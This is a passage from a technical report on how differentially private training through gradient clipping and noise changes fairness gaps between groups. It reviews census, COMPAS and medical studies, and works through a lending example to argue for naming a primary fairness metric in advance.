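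A group can therefore lose accuracy because it is small or because its gradients are large. The census data help separate the two causes. In the US income data known as Adult, men make up two thirds of the records, yet they lost 7.4 points of accuracy while women lost 2.8. The men's average gradient was about five times as large under private training as under non-private training, while the women's was nearly the same. Men still lost more accuracy when the experimenters sampled 14,000 people of each sex. In the Dutch census data, which has almost equal numbers of men and women, men lost 15.3 points and women lost 4.7. When the experimenters kept 30,000 men and 10,000 women, women lost 24.0 points and men lost 8.6. Fioretto and colleagues write that people often wrongly blame unbalanced data for the unequal harm, but the reversal in the Dutch data suggests that imbalance is a real cause,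 though not the only one.

Esipova, Ghomi and colleagues (2022), in *Disparate Impact in Differential Privacy from Gradient Misalignment*, asked whether clipping does more damage by shortening the step or by changing its direction. A larger learning rate can make up for a short step, but not for a step in the wrong direction. The researchers trained two models, without noise, on a set of digits with few images of an "8". One took steps in the correct direction but with the clipped length, and the other took steps of the original length in the clipped direction.

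| Error from clipping | Accuracy on "2" | Accuracy on "8" |
|---|---|---|
| Length only | 99.0% | 93.5% |
| Direction only | 96.8% | 84.1% |

The direction error did more harm, mostly to the rare digit. The comparison may exaggerate the difference, because real clipping also shortens the turned step, while this model was trained with the step at full length. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov's model with clipping but no noise had both errors and still reached 93% on the "8", although its other settings differed. A second experiment supports the explanation better. Esipova and colleagues scaled almost all gradients in a batch by the same factor instead of clipping them one by one, which nearly preserves the direction. This cut the accuracy loss on the "8" from 58 points to 19 at a privacy budget of 5.9.

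The damage also builds up during training. When clipping removes most of the length of a group's gradients, the model learns slowly about that group, so its errors persist and the gradients stay large. In Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov's digit experiment, the average gradient for the digit "8" reached a length of 170 under DP-SGD and was still 110 after 60 passes through the data. Without clipping or noise, it started at 12 and fell below 1. Farrand, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2020), in *Neither Private Nor Fair*, saw the consequence in models that detect smiles in celebrity photographs. The accuracy gap between women and men grew throughout private training but stayed roughly constant without privacy.

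### Noise moves the decision boundary

Tran, Dinh and Fioretto (2021), in *Differentially Private Empirical Risk Minimization under the Fairness Lens*, split the harm to a group into a part from clipping and a part from noise. They measure harm as excessive risk, the rise in the group's average loss. For group a, one training step adds approximately

$$\underbrace{\eta\,\langle g_a,\;g-\bar g\rangle+\tfrac{\eta^2}{2}\Big(\mathbb{E}[\bar g_B^{\top}H_a\bar g_B]-\mathbb{E}[g_B^{\top}H_a g_B]\Big)}_{\text{clipping}}\;+\;\underbrace{\tfrac{\eta^2}{2}\,\mathrm{Tr}(H_a)\,C^2\sigma^2}_{\text{noise}} .$$

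In this formula, $g_a$ is the average gradient of group a, $g$ is the average over all records, $\bar g$ is that same average after clipping, and the subscript $B$ means the average is over one batch. The Hessian matrix $H_a$ describes how sharply the group's loss curves as the parameters change, and $\mathrm{Tr}(H_a)$ is the sum of its diagonal entries. The product $\langle g_a, g-\bar g\rangle$ is large when clipping removes the part of the update that would have helped the group. In the map example, this product is 33 for group b and 0 for group a.

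In the noise term, only $\mathrm{Tr}(H_a)$ differs between groups. For a simple linear classifier, one person's contribution to it is proportional to

$$\|x\|^2\Big(1-\sum_k f_k^2\Big),$$

where $x$ is the person's data and $f_k$ the probability that the model gives to class $k$. With two classes, the bracket is 0.5 for someone with a 50% probability of repaying, 0.18 at 90% and 0.02 at 99%. An applicant on the decision boundary is therefore about 25 times as sensitive to noise as one whom the model is 99% sure about, if their data are of similar size. A group with many uncertain cases, or with unusually large input values, suffers more from the same noise.

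Where the loss curves upwards, random moves raise it on average, which is why the noise term in the formula is positive. Esipova and colleagues think noise matters less than clipping because it has no preferred direction and tends to cancel out over many steps, but this cancellation applies to the model's average path, not to the loss. Yao and Juarez instead count noise as necessary for the unequal harm and clipping as unnecessary. Part of their argument is true by definition, since a method without any noise would not be differentially private. Evidence also comes from Tran and colleagues, who trained logistic regressions without clipping, added noise directly to the finished models' parameters, and found higher excessive risk in groups with a larger $\mathrm{Tr}(H_a)$.

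In DP-SGD, clipping and noise reinforce each other. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov suspect that noise alone did little damage to the "8" class because its gradients were long enough to outweigh the noise. Clipping cuts those gradients to length 1, which makes them about the same size as the noise.

Excessive risk does not show which decisions change, and a small shift of the decision boundary can greatly change who gets a loan while leaving accuracy almost the same. Suppose the lender accepts everyone with a score above 50%, and its scores are accurate, so that 52 of every 100 applicants with a score of 52% would repay. If noise moves the boundary slightly and the model now refuses 100 such applicants, it makes 52 new errors by refusing those who would repay and corrects 48 old ones by refusing those who would not. The model makes only 4 more errors in total, but accepts 100 fewer people.

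### The lender after private training

Suppose the lender with equal error rates retrains its model with DP-SGD. The true and false positive rates, previously 80% and 20% in both groups, are now 70% and 20% in group a, and 50% and 10% in group b. With 1,000 applicants in each group and base rates of 50% and 30%, the counts are:

| True label | a: accepted | a: refused | b: accepted | b: refused |
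|---|---|---|---|---|
| Would repay | 350 | 150 | 150 | 150 |
| Would default | 100 | 400 | 70 | 630 |

The four gaps, in points, move in different directions and by very different amounts.

| Gap | Non-private baseline | Private model |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0 | 3 |
| Demographic parity | 12 | 23 |
| Equalized odds | 0 | 20 |
| Predictive parity | 17 | 10 |

Accuracy is now 75% in group a and 78% in group b. An evaluator who looked only at accuracy would find a small gap and conclude that privacy had cost group a more, 5 points against 2. Yet half of the creditworthy applicants in group b no longer get a loan, up from a fifth. The reason is visible in how the two rates respond to a change in the model. For a group with base rate $p$,

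$$\Delta\,\text{accuracy}=p\,\Delta\mathrm{TPR}-(1-p)\,\Delta\mathrm{FPR},\qquad \Delta\,\text{acceptance rate}=p\,\Delta\mathrm{TPR}+(1-p)\,\Delta\mathrm{FPR}.$$

In group b the model accepts 90 fewer people who would repay and 70 fewer who would default. The first change lowers accuracy by 9 points and the second raises it by 7, so accuracy falls by 2 points. Both changes lower the acceptance rate, which falls by 16 points. Of the 160 applicants no longer accepted, 56% would have repaid, as one would expect if most of them were near the decision boundary.

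The acceptance rate in group a falls by only 5 points, so the demographic parity gap almost doubles, from 12 points to 23. In the three-part split from the previous section, unequal true positive rates now contribute 10 points and unequal false positive rates 5, where both contributed nothing before. The base-rate part falls from 12 points to 8 because the private model is less informative. An evaluator who assumed the base-rate part was still 12 points would attribute 11 points to the new errors instead of 15.

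The equalized odds gap is the 20-point difference between the true positive rates, 70% and 50%. The false positive rates differ by 10 points, which favours group b if defaulting on a loan is considered a harm to the borrower. The metric doesn't reflect this difference because it is the smaller of the two.

Predictive parity improves because precision depends on the ratio of the false positive rate to the true positive rate. In group b that ratio falls from 0.25 to 0.20, and precision rises from 63% to 68%. In group a the ratio rises to 0.29, and precision falls from 80% to 78%. Approved applicants in the two groups therefore repay at more similar rates. The share of refused applicants who would have repaid also becomes slightly more similar, rising from 20% to 27% in group a and from 10% to 19% in group b. Both parts of sufficiency improve, while separation and independence get worse.

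Privacy noise doesn't always have these effects. If the noise had moved the boundary the other way and the model had accepted more people in group b, the demographic parity gap could have narrowed.

### Models that hardly distinguish between people

If the lender adds enough noise, the model may learn little beyond the most common outcome. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov saw a milder form of this in their next-word experiment, where the private models concentrated on the most popular words. Clipping and noise eliminated the large updates from more complex texts but not the small updates from simple texts, which pointed in similar directions.

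For the lender, a collapsed model refuses nearly everyone. If it refuses everyone, the acceptance rate, true positive rate and false positive rate are all zero in both groups, so the demographic parity and equalized odds gaps are zero too. Precision is undefined because there are no accepted applicants. Accuracy equals the share of applicants who would default, which is 50% in group a and 70% in group b, so the accuracy gap equals the base-rate gap of 20 points.

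The following table adds two models that lose information in other ways. One cancels half of the baseline's acceptances at random, and the other decides each application by coin flip. Gaps are in points.

| Model | Overall accuracy | Accuracy gap | Demographic parity gap | Equalized odds gap | Predictive parity gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Non-private baseline | 80% | 0 | 12 | 0 | 17 |
| Half of acceptances cancelled | 70% | 10 | 6 | 0 | 17 |
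| Everyone refused | 60% | 20 | 0 | 0 | undefined |
| Coin flip | 50% | 0 | 0 | 0 | 20 |

As the model moves from the baseline towards refusing everyone, the accuracy gap grows while the demographic parity gap shrinks. The coin flip, the least accurate model in the table, has a gap only on predictive parity, because its precision for each group equals that group's base rate.

Farrand and colleagues found that gaps between groups shrank at very tight privacy budgets. They trained models on 30,000 photographs, half of them showing a smile, and varied the share of men from 0.1% to 30%.

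| Privacy budget | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| No privacy | 91.7% |
| ε = 16.2 | 87.5% |
| ε = 4.98 | 85.6% |
| ε = 1.15 | 71.1% |

Except at the most extreme imbalance, the model with the tightest budget had the accuracy gap closest to that of the non-private baseline. In a comparison of clipping norms with 30% men, it also had the smallest gap, at 4.2 points. A smaller budget therefore does not always produce a larger accuracy gap. Farrand and colleagues explain that the classifier becomes less unequal because it is "almost random" at this point. That is an exaggeration, since the model is right 71% of the time and guessing would be right about 50% of the time, but it is plausible that the gap narrows as the model gets closer to guessing.

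Farrand and colleagues also measured demographic parity and equal opportunity. On the most unbalanced data, the model with the tightest privacy budget did better on the first and worse on the second. They suspect that falling precision is the cause. They assume that smiles are equally common among women and men, in which case base rates contribute nothing to the demographic parity gap. A wider gap in true positive rates can then accompany a narrower gap in acceptance rates only if the false positive rates shift in the opposite direction. The model would miss more smiles in one group and also falsely detect more smiles in that group. These errors offset each other in the group's acceptance rate, which fits their explanation.

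Demelius and colleagues give the clearest example of a near-collapse, using COMPAS data with sex as the protected attribute. The acceptance rate here is the share of defendants whom the model predicts will be arrested again. They trained small neural networks at a privacy budget of 5. The untuned private model used the settings of the best non-private model, such as its learning rate and batch size, except for the clipping norm, for which the table uses the best value tried. The tuned private model had its own settings. They repeated the comparison, choosing the best settings by accuracy, by AUC, and by the area under the precision-recall curve (AUC-PR), which summarizes precision at different true positive rates. In the table, "performance" is the measure used to choose the settings, and a gap of 0.05 is 5 points.

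| Chosen by | Model | Performance | Performance gap | Demographic parity gap | Equalized odds gap | Predictive parity gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | Non-private | 0.653 | 0.049 | 0.264 | 0.244 | 0.036 |
| Accuracy | Private, untuned | 0.546 | 0.115 | 0.050 | 0.073 | undefined |
| Accuracy | Private, tuned | 0.648 | 0.027 | 0.270 | 0.285 | 0.076 |
| AUC | Non-private | 0.698 | 0.008 | 0.274 | 0.288 | 0.079 |
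| AUC | Private, untuned | 0.689 | 0.024 | 0.331 | 0.388 | 0.097 |
| AUC | Private, tuned | 0.704 | 0.007 | 0.283 | 0.305 | 0.081 |
| AUC-PR | Non-private | 0.684 | 0.136 | 0.310 | 0.346 | 0.086 |
| AUC-PR | Private, untuned | 0.660 | 0.166 | 0.262 | 0.294 | 0.099 |
| AUC-PR | Private, tuned | 0.692 | 0.145 | 0.334 | 0.372 | 0.062 |

With settings chosen by accuracy, the untuned private model's demographic parity gap fell from 26 points to 5, and its equalized odds gap from 24 to 7. These drops may not reflect real progress, because the model was right for only 55% of the defendants, and a model that never predicts a re-arrest would be right for 52%. The base rates of re-arrest are 50% for men and apparently 39% for women. (The published figure for women is 29%, but it is listed beside 61% for the other label, and only 39% fits the overall rate of 48%.) A model that never predicts a re-arrest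 would therefore have an accuracy gap of about 11 points, close to the 11.5 that Demelius and colleagues measured.

They report the predictive parity gap as undefined because the model predicted only negatives. But at least one of the five training runs behind each figure must have predicted some re-arrests, since otherwise the average demographic parity gap would be zero instead of 5 points. With the worst clipping norm, the models came closer to predicting only negatives, with an accuracy of 53% and a demographic parity gap of 2 points.

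The tuned private model's accuracy recovered to 65%, and its demographic parity and equalized odds gaps returned to 27 and 29 points, slightly above the baseline. This confirms that the untuned model's small gaps came from lost information. The paper's main results table marks only significant deterioration. It therefore shows that the untuned model did no harm on these two metrics, but not that the gaps had fallen because the model had nearly stopped predicting re-arrests.

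The result reversed when Demelius and colleagues kept the same data, training method and privacy budget but chose the settings by AUC. The untuned private model ranked defendants almost as well as the baseline, but its demographic parity gap rose from 27 to 33 points and its equalized odds gap from 29 to 39, both statistically significant increases. With settings chosen by AUC-PR, both gaps fell again, by about 5 points each, although the model had lost little performance, so a fall in these gaps does not prove that a model has collapsed.

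A useless model can still have large gaps. With the settings chosen by AUC and the worst clipping norm, the private model's AUC was 0.50, no better than a random ranking. Yet its demographic parity gap averaged 23 points and its equalized odds gap 25, with large differences between the five runs. Farrand and colleagues concluded that a more random model is fairer, which holds if the randomness is the same for both groups, as with a coin flip. But noise can also leave a model with an arbitrary boundary that happens to separate men from women but barely predicts who will be arrested again.

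## Choosing which metrics to report

The lender could truthfully describe the private model from the previous section in several ways. Privacy narrowed the predictive parity gap by 7 points and widened the accuracy gap by only 3. It also opened a 20-point gap between the groups' true positive rates. Someone who chooses a metric after seeing these results can pick the one that supports the conclusion they want, so evaluators should choose their metrics before training starts.

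Choosing metrics early also helps in practice, because they determine what test data the evaluator needs. Demographic parity requires only the model's decisions and each person's group, such as their age range. Equalized odds also requires true outcomes, including those of people the model refuses, and a lender has no such outcomes for the kind of applicant it has always turned down.

### What each metric adds and misses

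A sensible minimum is one metric for each of independence, separation and sufficiency, plus the accuracy gap. Because the three criteria conflict when base rates differ, a small gap on one is little evidence of a small gap on the others. Two metrics from the same class, such as the difference and the ratio of acceptance rates, are mostly redundant.

Mitchell, Potash and colleagues (2020), in *Prediction-Based Decisions and Fairness*, give reasons for using each metric, based partly on whose viewpoint it reflects. Demographic parity suits decisions where everyone wants the same outcome whatever their true label, such as university admission or release before trial. Lending is less clear, because borrowers who can't repay a loan damage their credit record. Demographic parity also requires only the decisions, which are easier to observe than errors. A court knows how many people it detained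 from each group, but not how many of them would have committed a crime if released.

Demographic parity ignores the true labels, so it can miss errors caused by privacy noise. If the noise makes the lender refuse 50 people in group b who would repay and accept 50 others in that group who would default, the acceptance rate and the demographic parity gap stay the same.

Equalized odds reflects the viewpoint of the people the model judges. But an evaluator who uses it has to trust the labels, which can be wrong. Mitchell and colleagues give the example of lending, where bank records omit informal loans. Immigrant communities have historically used these loans more, so the records can understate how reliably these borrowers repay.

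Suppose that 300 of the 1,000 applicants in group b would repay, but the records wrongly mark 60 of them as defaulters. A model that accepts exactly the right 300 people then appears to accept 60 of 760 defaulters, a false positive rate of 8%. If the records for group a are correct, the same model has a false positive rate of zero for that group. The evaluator would find an equalized odds gap of 8 points in a perfect model, and a developer could close the gap only by making the model less accurate.

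In *Towards Equalised Odds as Fairness Metric in Academic Performance Prediction*, Dunkelau and Duong (2022) choose between equalized odds and demographic parity for a university system that flags students at risk of failing so that staff can help them. They recommend equalized odds if the differences between groups in the recorded outcomes are real, and demographic parity if the differences come from discrimination or faulty measurement.

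For the university, they choose equalized odds, although they accept that grading is biased. They argue that final grades follow from earlier grades, so earlier grades explain any difference between groups in final grades. This shows only that biased records predict later biased records. The choice still makes sense for an early-warning system, because a student heading for a low grade needs help whether or not the grading was fair. The same reasoning would be much weaker for admissions, where a student would lose a place because teachers had marked them down unfairly.

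Predictive parity reflects the viewpoint of the person making the decision, who knows the prediction but not yet the outcome. It can hide unequal error rates, as it does for the private lender. Dunkelau and Duong set predictive parity aside because earlier theoretical work found no support for it under either assumption about the labels. That is a weak reason to leave it out of an evaluation, since a loan officer or doctor still needs to know whether a positive prediction is equally reliable for every group.

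The accuracy gap suits cases where false positives and false negatives are equally harmful. It is also the only metric that allows comparison with most earlier experiments on differential privacy, and it works for tasks such as recognizing digits, where no label is more favorable than another.

Some evaluators report an AUC gap, which is reasonable before anyone has chosen a threshold. Once there is a threshold, decisions can change a lot without changing the AUC. Suppose private training lowers every score in group b by 10 percentage points. The ranking within the group stays the same, so its AUC does not change. But if a lender accepts everyone with a score above 50%, it now refuses all the people in group b who used to score between 50% and 60%.

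### What earlier studies measured

For their 2025 survey, Yao and Juarez searched for research on why private learning is unfair and selected 20 of the more than 200 papers they found. They listed ten factors from these papers that may contribute to the unfairness, including clipping, noise, dataset size and each group's distance from the decision boundary. For each factor, they recorded the fairness metrics on which at least one study had found supporting evidence. The following totals count their entries by metric.

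| Metric | Factors with supporting evidence, out of 10 |
|---|---|
| Accuracy gap | 8 |
| Demographic parity gap | 5 |
| Equalized odds gap | 5 |
| Difference in average loss | 5 |
| Equal opportunity gap | 4 |
| Predictive parity gap | 3 |
| False positive rate gap alone | 1 |

Few of the studies measured predictive parity, so its low count doesn't mean that privacy affects it less. Its three entries come from two papers. The counts for demographic parity, equalized odds and equal opportunity are also weaker evidence than they appear, because one 2023 paper by Mangold and colleagues supports four entries for each. The evidence on clipping and noise, the two parts of DP-SGD that researchers have studied most, covers only accuracy and average loss. Yao and Juarez doubt that average loss reveals much about the other metrics, since a model can have a high loss on an example and still classify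 it correctly.

Before 2023, studies usually analysed one fairness metric, or two at most. Since then, more studies have used at least three.

Yao and Juarez attribute seemingly contradictory results partly to differing definitions of fairness. The COMPAS experiments of Demelius and colleagues show how this can happen even with a single model. In their untuned private model with settings chosen by accuracy, privacy more than doubled the accuracy gap between men and women but cut the gap in acceptance rates by four fifths. Two teams that each measured a different one of these gaps would have correctly reported opposite effects of privacy.

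Yao and Juarez want research on the effects of differential privacy to include several metrics wherever possible. They accept a narrower focus, such as demographic parity for college admissions, when a study concerns one application and the researchers justify the choice.

### Medical diagnosis as an example

In medicine, most researchers who train private models don't check fairness. Mohammadi, Vejdanihemmat and colleagues (2025), in *Differential Privacy for Deep Learning in Medicine*, reviewed 74 studies and listed only five that examined how privacy affects different groups of patients. Three of the five share a lead author, Soroosh Tayebi Arasteh, who is also the review's corresponding author, so few independent teams have contributed evidence.

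The underdiagnosis rate, a metric specific to medicine, is the share of ill patients whom the model labels healthy. This is the false negative rate, or 100% minus the true positive rate, so a gap in underdiagnosis is the same as the equal opportunity gap, and reporting both adds no information.

An ill patient who gets no diagnosis may go untreated, which is the case for making underdiagnosis a central metric. Seyyed-Kalantari, Zhang and colleagues (2021) argue in *Underdiagnosis bias of artificial intelligence algorithms applied to chest radiographs* that underdiagnosis rates should be equal even when a disease is rarer in one group. If a model misses more ill Black patients because fewer Black patients have the disease, those patients are still at a disadvantage. Demographic parity makes much less sense here. Mohammadi and colleagues warn that equal outcomes across age groups may be inappropriate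 when a disease becomes more common with age for biological reasons.

Medical researchers also often report AUC separately for each group. A model can have a high overall AUC and still be unfair. *Demographic bias of expert-level vision-language foundation models in medical imaging* (2025) reports AUCs of 0.92 to 0.94 for a model that diagnosed three conditions about as well as radiologists or better, but the model also showed substantial fairness disparities compared with the radiologists.

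A chest X-ray study in the review shows another limit of AUC. In *Private, fair and accurate*, Tayebi Arasteh, Ziller and colleagues (2023) pretrained a model on a public collection, trained it on 153,502 chest X-rays to detect eight findings, and tested it on another 39,809. The average AUC was 89.7% without privacy, 87.4% at ε = 7.89 and 83.1% at ε = 0.29. AUC rose steadily as the privacy budget grew, but accuracy and the true positive rate changed less consistently. The researchers attribute this to having optimized the models for AUC.

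Tayebi Arasteh and colleagues conclude that privacy mostly did not increase discrimination by age or sex. Older patients were at a slight disadvantage with and without privacy, and patients under 30, the smallest age group, benefited more as privacy became stronger. The fairness measure behind this conclusion is an accuracy gap, computed from the share of correct predictions. The study calls it "statistical parity difference", which is usually another name for the demographic parity gap. Mohammadi and colleagues define the term in that usual sense and cite this study as an example.

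The mix-up hides a real disagreement. The X-ray result and Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov's 2019 experiments both concern accuracy, but a reader of the review could think they concern different metrics and are therefore compatible. Something other than the choice of metric must explain their different results, perhaps the size and quality of the X-ray dataset, as Tayebi Arasteh and colleagues suggest. They calculated underdiagnosis rates only for a smaller collection of 1,625 abdominal CT scans, where the rates broadly followed the same trends as the accuracy gap.

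Definitions of equalized odds vary too. Mohammadi and colleagues add the gaps in true and false positive rates, while this report uses the larger gap. The private lender, with gaps of 20 and 10 points, scores 30 by their formula and 20 by the one used here. Evaluations should therefore give the formula next to the metric's name.

A later study, *Differential privacy enables fair and accurate AI-based analysis of speech disorders* (Tayebi Arasteh, Lotfinia and colleagues, 2024), reports two metrics and shows how much the choice of metric can matter. It used recordings of 2,839 German speakers, 860 of them for testing. The model distinguishes healthy speech from three conditions, including cleft lip and palate. Overall accuracy fell from 99.1% without privacy to 95.3% at ε = 7.51. The table shows the gaps for cleft lip and palate, in points. A positive number means the model did better for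 women than for men, or for children under 15 than for people aged 15 to 30.

| Privacy budget | Sex: accuracy gap | Sex: true positive rate gap | Age: accuracy gap | Age: true positive rate gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No privacy | +1.1 | +1.3 | +2.1 | +1.9 |
| ε = 7.51 | +1.5 | +4.7 | +8.7 | +13.8 |
| ε = 2.77 | +2.1 | +2.4 | +4.6 | +3.0 |
| ε = 0.87 | −0.8 | +3.4 | +3.4 | +5.4 |

At the tightest privacy budget, the model was slightly less accurate for women than for men, but it detected the condition in a larger share of the women who had it than of the men who had it. This is probably because only about one in six test speakers had the condition, so accuracy mostly reflects how the model classifies speakers without it. A few more false positives among women would outweigh the better detection. An evaluator concerned about missed diagnoses would learn little from the accuracy gap in this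 case.

Tayebi Arasteh and colleagues conclude that fairness between the sexes held up well at ε = 7.51 and that age deserves more attention. For cleft lip and palate, the accuracy gap between the sexes grew by only 0.4 points, which supports the first conclusion, but the gap in true positive rates grew by 3.4 points. The researchers are right to worry about age, although the age gaps are very uncertain because the test set included only 21 people aged 15 to 30 with the condition.

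The review ends its discussion of fairness metrics with four recommendations for future studies:

1. Report several fairness metrics.
2. Justify the choice of protected attributes, such as age or sex, by their clinical relevance.
3. Show the results for each subgroup at several privacy budgets.
4. Calibrate the scores or adjust them after training if a metric relies on predicted probabilities.

The speech study supports the third recommendation. Its age gaps for cleft lip and palate were largest at the loosest private budget. For healthy speech, the accuracy gap between the same age groups was largest at the strictest budget, at 10.0 points, and was only 1.2 points at the loosest. A team that tested only one of these budgets would have underestimated one of the gaps. Developers need calibration data separate from the training records to follow the fourth recommendation without using more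 of the privacy budget. The recommendations mainly lack advice on which metrics to choose or when. Mohammadi and colleagues acknowledge that researchers haven't agreed on which metrics are most clinically meaningful.

### Naming a primary metric in advance

One objection to reporting several metrics is that it makes cherry-picking easier. For sex alone, the speech study has two metrics, four diagnostic categories and five privacy budgets, which makes 40 gaps for the private models. Some will look good by chance, and a developer can put those in the summary. Even an honest developer may find that some gaps grew and others shrank, and have no way to decide whether to use the model. A single metric that everyone has agreed on beforehand avoids both problems.

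However, reporting a single metric can also conceal most of the harm. If the lender reports only predictive parity, which improved, its table will omit any harm that other metrics would show.

Researchers running clinical trials face a similar problem, and they register a primary outcome before the trial begins. They still report the other outcomes, but the primary one determines whether the trial succeeded. When they test whether a new treatment is no worse than an old one, they also set in advance how much worse it may be. An evaluator of a private model can do the same by naming one primary metric and the largest acceptable worsening from the non-private baseline. Statistical corrections for testing many metrics reduce the risk of chance findings, but they can't determine which errors matter most.

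That judgment should depend on who bears each kind of error. A few cases show how the reasoning can lead to different metrics.

| Decision | Error of most concern | Possible primary metric |
|---|---|---|
| Screening for a treatable disease | An ill patient gets no diagnosis | True positive rate gap |
| Detention before trial | A court detains someone who would not have reoffended | False positive rate gap |
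| Extra help for struggling students | Staff overlook a student who needs help, or single out one who doesn't | Equalized odds gap |
| Admissions, with labels from biased past decisions | Unknown, because the labels are unreliable | Demographic parity gap |

A bank bears much of the cost of a default, so it already has a strong incentive to watch for defaults. Wrong refusals harm creditworthy applicants, which makes the gap in true positive rates between groups a reasonable primary metric. The bank might allow this gap to grow by at most 3 points. It should also limit the fall in each group's true positive rate, say to 5 points, because a model that refuses nearly everyone has almost no gap.

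In group b, 300 of every 1,000 applicants would repay, so the tolerated fall of 5 points in the true positive rate means that 15 more of them are denied a loan. The private lender from the previous section clearly fails both limits, because its gap grew by 20 points and the true positive rate in group b fell by 30 points, or 90 people. It would have passed if it had named the accuracy gap as its primary metric, with the same tolerance of 3 points.

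For detecting cleft lip and palate, a tolerance of 3 points on the true positive rate gap between the sexes would have ruled out the speech model at ε = 7.51 but allowed the more private models at ε = 2.77 and ε = 0.87. Stronger privacy is unlikely to have narrowed the gap, so chance may explain part of the difference. A tolerance is therefore useful only if the test set is large enough to detect a change of that size.

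Naming a metric in advance doesn't prevent all manipulation. A developer who expects noise to make the model refuse more people in both groups could choose demographic parity because the gap in acceptance rates will probably shrink. The written justification should therefore be based on the harm each error causes, and someone outside the development team should approve it before training. The people affected may also disagree with the experts. Dunkelau and Duong recommend equalized odds, but they cite a survey in which students cared about how outcomes were distributed, which fits demographic parity better.

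These metrics also treat all errors of the same kind as equally serious. Mitchell and colleagues point out that refusing a loan for education can affect a person very differently from refusing one for a holiday home. No choice of primary metric resolves this, which is another reason to publish the remaining results. For yes-or-no decisions, the simplest way is to print the four confusion matrix counts for each group, under both the private model and the baseline. Readers who prefer a different primary metric can then calculate it themselves, unless it is AUC, which requires the scores.

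## Setting up the comparison: baseline, tuning and privacy budget

Before applying a rule that a gap may grow by at most 3 points, the evaluator has to decide which models to compare. This includes choosing the private model's training settings, or hyperparameters. Settings that work well without privacy can work badly with noise, as they did in the COMPAS experiments of Demelius and colleagues. Suppose the lender reuses its non-private model's best settings for DP-SGD and finds that a gap has grown by 8 points. With a better learning rate, the gap might have grown by only 2 points at the same privacy budget.

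Santana de Oliveira and colleagues point out that earlier studies of privacy and fairness mostly reused the non-private model's settings for the private model, and so compared a good non-private model with a poor private one. They tuned the private models by trying many settings under DP-SGD and keeping the best, then tested whether these models still looked less fair.

### Three models on five datasets

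The study used five tabular datasets. The models predict whether a person earns more than $50,000 (Adult, from the 1994 US census, and ACS Income, from a 2018 survey of Californians), whether a person has a job (ACS Employment, from the same survey), whether a law student will pass the bar exam (LSAC), and whether the police will arrest a defendant again (COMPAS).

Sex and race together define the groups, so black women and black men are separate groups. LSAC and COMPAS have six groups, Adult has ten, and the two survey datasets have 17 each. With so many groups, each gap is the difference between the highest and lowest group values, and a very small group can determine it.

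For each dataset, the researchers trained three kinds of neural network:

- The non-private baseline uses the settings that gave the highest AUC without privacy.
- The untuned private model uses the baseline's settings with DP-SGD.
- The tuned private model uses the settings that gave the highest AUC with DP-SGD.

The search covered 288 combinations of settings for the baseline and 864 for the tuned private model, because each combination was also tried with three clipping norms. The researchers scored each combination by cross-validation. They split the training data into five parts, trained on four and tested on the fifth, repeating this so that each part was the test once. They trained every final model ten times and measured the gaps on separate test data, with a cut-off of 50% for a positive prediction.

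They wanted both private models to have the same total privacy budget. For the tuned model, they added up three costs:

1. One training run has a budget of ε = 5. Cross-validation trains on each record four times, which makes 20.
2. Choosing the best settings adds 2.
3. Training the final model adds 5.

The total privacy budget is 27. The untuned model needs no private search, so its only training run uses the whole budget. Although this is more than five times the budget of the tuned model's final run, the untuned model had a lower AUC on every dataset. Its AUC was 0.85 on Adult, compared with 0.90 for the tuned model, and 0.53 on COMPAS, compared with 0.69. Training continued until the budget ran out, so the extra budget may have allowed more steps with unsuitable settings.

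### The tuned model against the baseline

The table shows how each measure changed from the non-private baseline to the tuned private model. Gaps are in points.

| Dataset | Overall AUC | AUC gap | Demographic parity gap | Equalized odds gap | Predictive parity gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | 0.906 → 0.901 | 12.6 → 18.4 | 27.5 → 23.8 | 78.5 → 80.0 | 94.0 → 80.0 |
| ACS Income | 0.888 → 0.882 | 25.5 → 22.3 | 42.2 → 25.6 | 43.6 → 37.6 | 35.5 → 40.3 |
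| ACS Employment | 0.884 → 0.870 | 34.0 → 20.7 | 43.8 → 31.5 | 58.8 → 28.7 | 55.3 → 29.7 |
| LSAC | 0.834 → 0.796 | 4.4 → 5.8 | 30.6 → 16.9 | 25.5 → 19.8 | 16.9 → 22.0 |
| COMPAS | 0.690 → 0.686 | 11.6 → 8.2 | 51.0 → 36.9 | 55.9 → 37.3 | 33.5 → 31.7 |

The demographic parity gap fell on all five datasets, the equalized odds gap on four, and the predictive parity and AUC gaps on three each. Santana de Oliveira and colleagues conclude that DP-SGD does not systematically make models less fair. These results support that conclusion better than the stronger claim that DP-SGD makes models fairer.

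The metrics move in opposite directions even on ACS Income, which the study presents as a clear success. Its text says that all disparities on this dataset decreased significantly, but its table shows that the predictive parity gap rose from 35.5 to 40.3 points while the demographic parity gap fell from 42.2 to 25.6. An evaluator who had chosen predictive parity as the primary metric, with a tolerance of 3 points, would have rejected this model.

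That rise may depend on two people. Across the 16 groups in the study's detailed results for ACS Income, average precision ranges from 62% to 95% for the baseline, a gap of 34 points, and from 60% to 83% for the tuned model, a gap of 23. By these figures, predictive parity improved. The tuned model's gap would be 40 points if one more group had a precision of 100%, and the dataset does contain a seventeenth group, Alaska Native women, with two members.

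The detailed results also show that the baseline and the tuned model were tested on different test sets, which is a more basic problem. For men in the category "Amerindian Tribes", the baseline's rates on ACS Income correspond to 18 people, 8 of them with high incomes, while the tuned model's correspond to 10 people, 3 of them with high incomes. On ACS Employment, 11 of 14 men in this category have a job in the baseline's test set, and 6 of 13 in the tuned model's. Some of the change in the gaps may therefore come from testing on different people.

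This particularly weakens the ACS Employment result, the largest improvement in the table. The baseline's 55-point predictive parity gap is between the men and women of the same category, who total 27 people. Comparing both models on one fixed test set would have avoided the problem without reducing privacy.

LSAC gives a more reliable example of the metrics disagreeing, because even its smallest group has about 200 people in the test data. The demographic parity gap fell by 14 points and the equalized odds gap by 6, while the predictive parity gap rose by 5 and the AUC gap by 1. LSAC also had the largest loss in overall AUC, 3.8 points, so the model may accept groups at more similar rates partly because it is worse at distinguishing students who will pass from those who won't.

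The researchers chose settings by AUC but measured decisions at a fixed 50% cut-off, so the gaps in all of these comparisons could change merely because DP-SGD pushed scores up or down. The lender could check for this by also comparing the models at cut-offs that give the same total number of loans.

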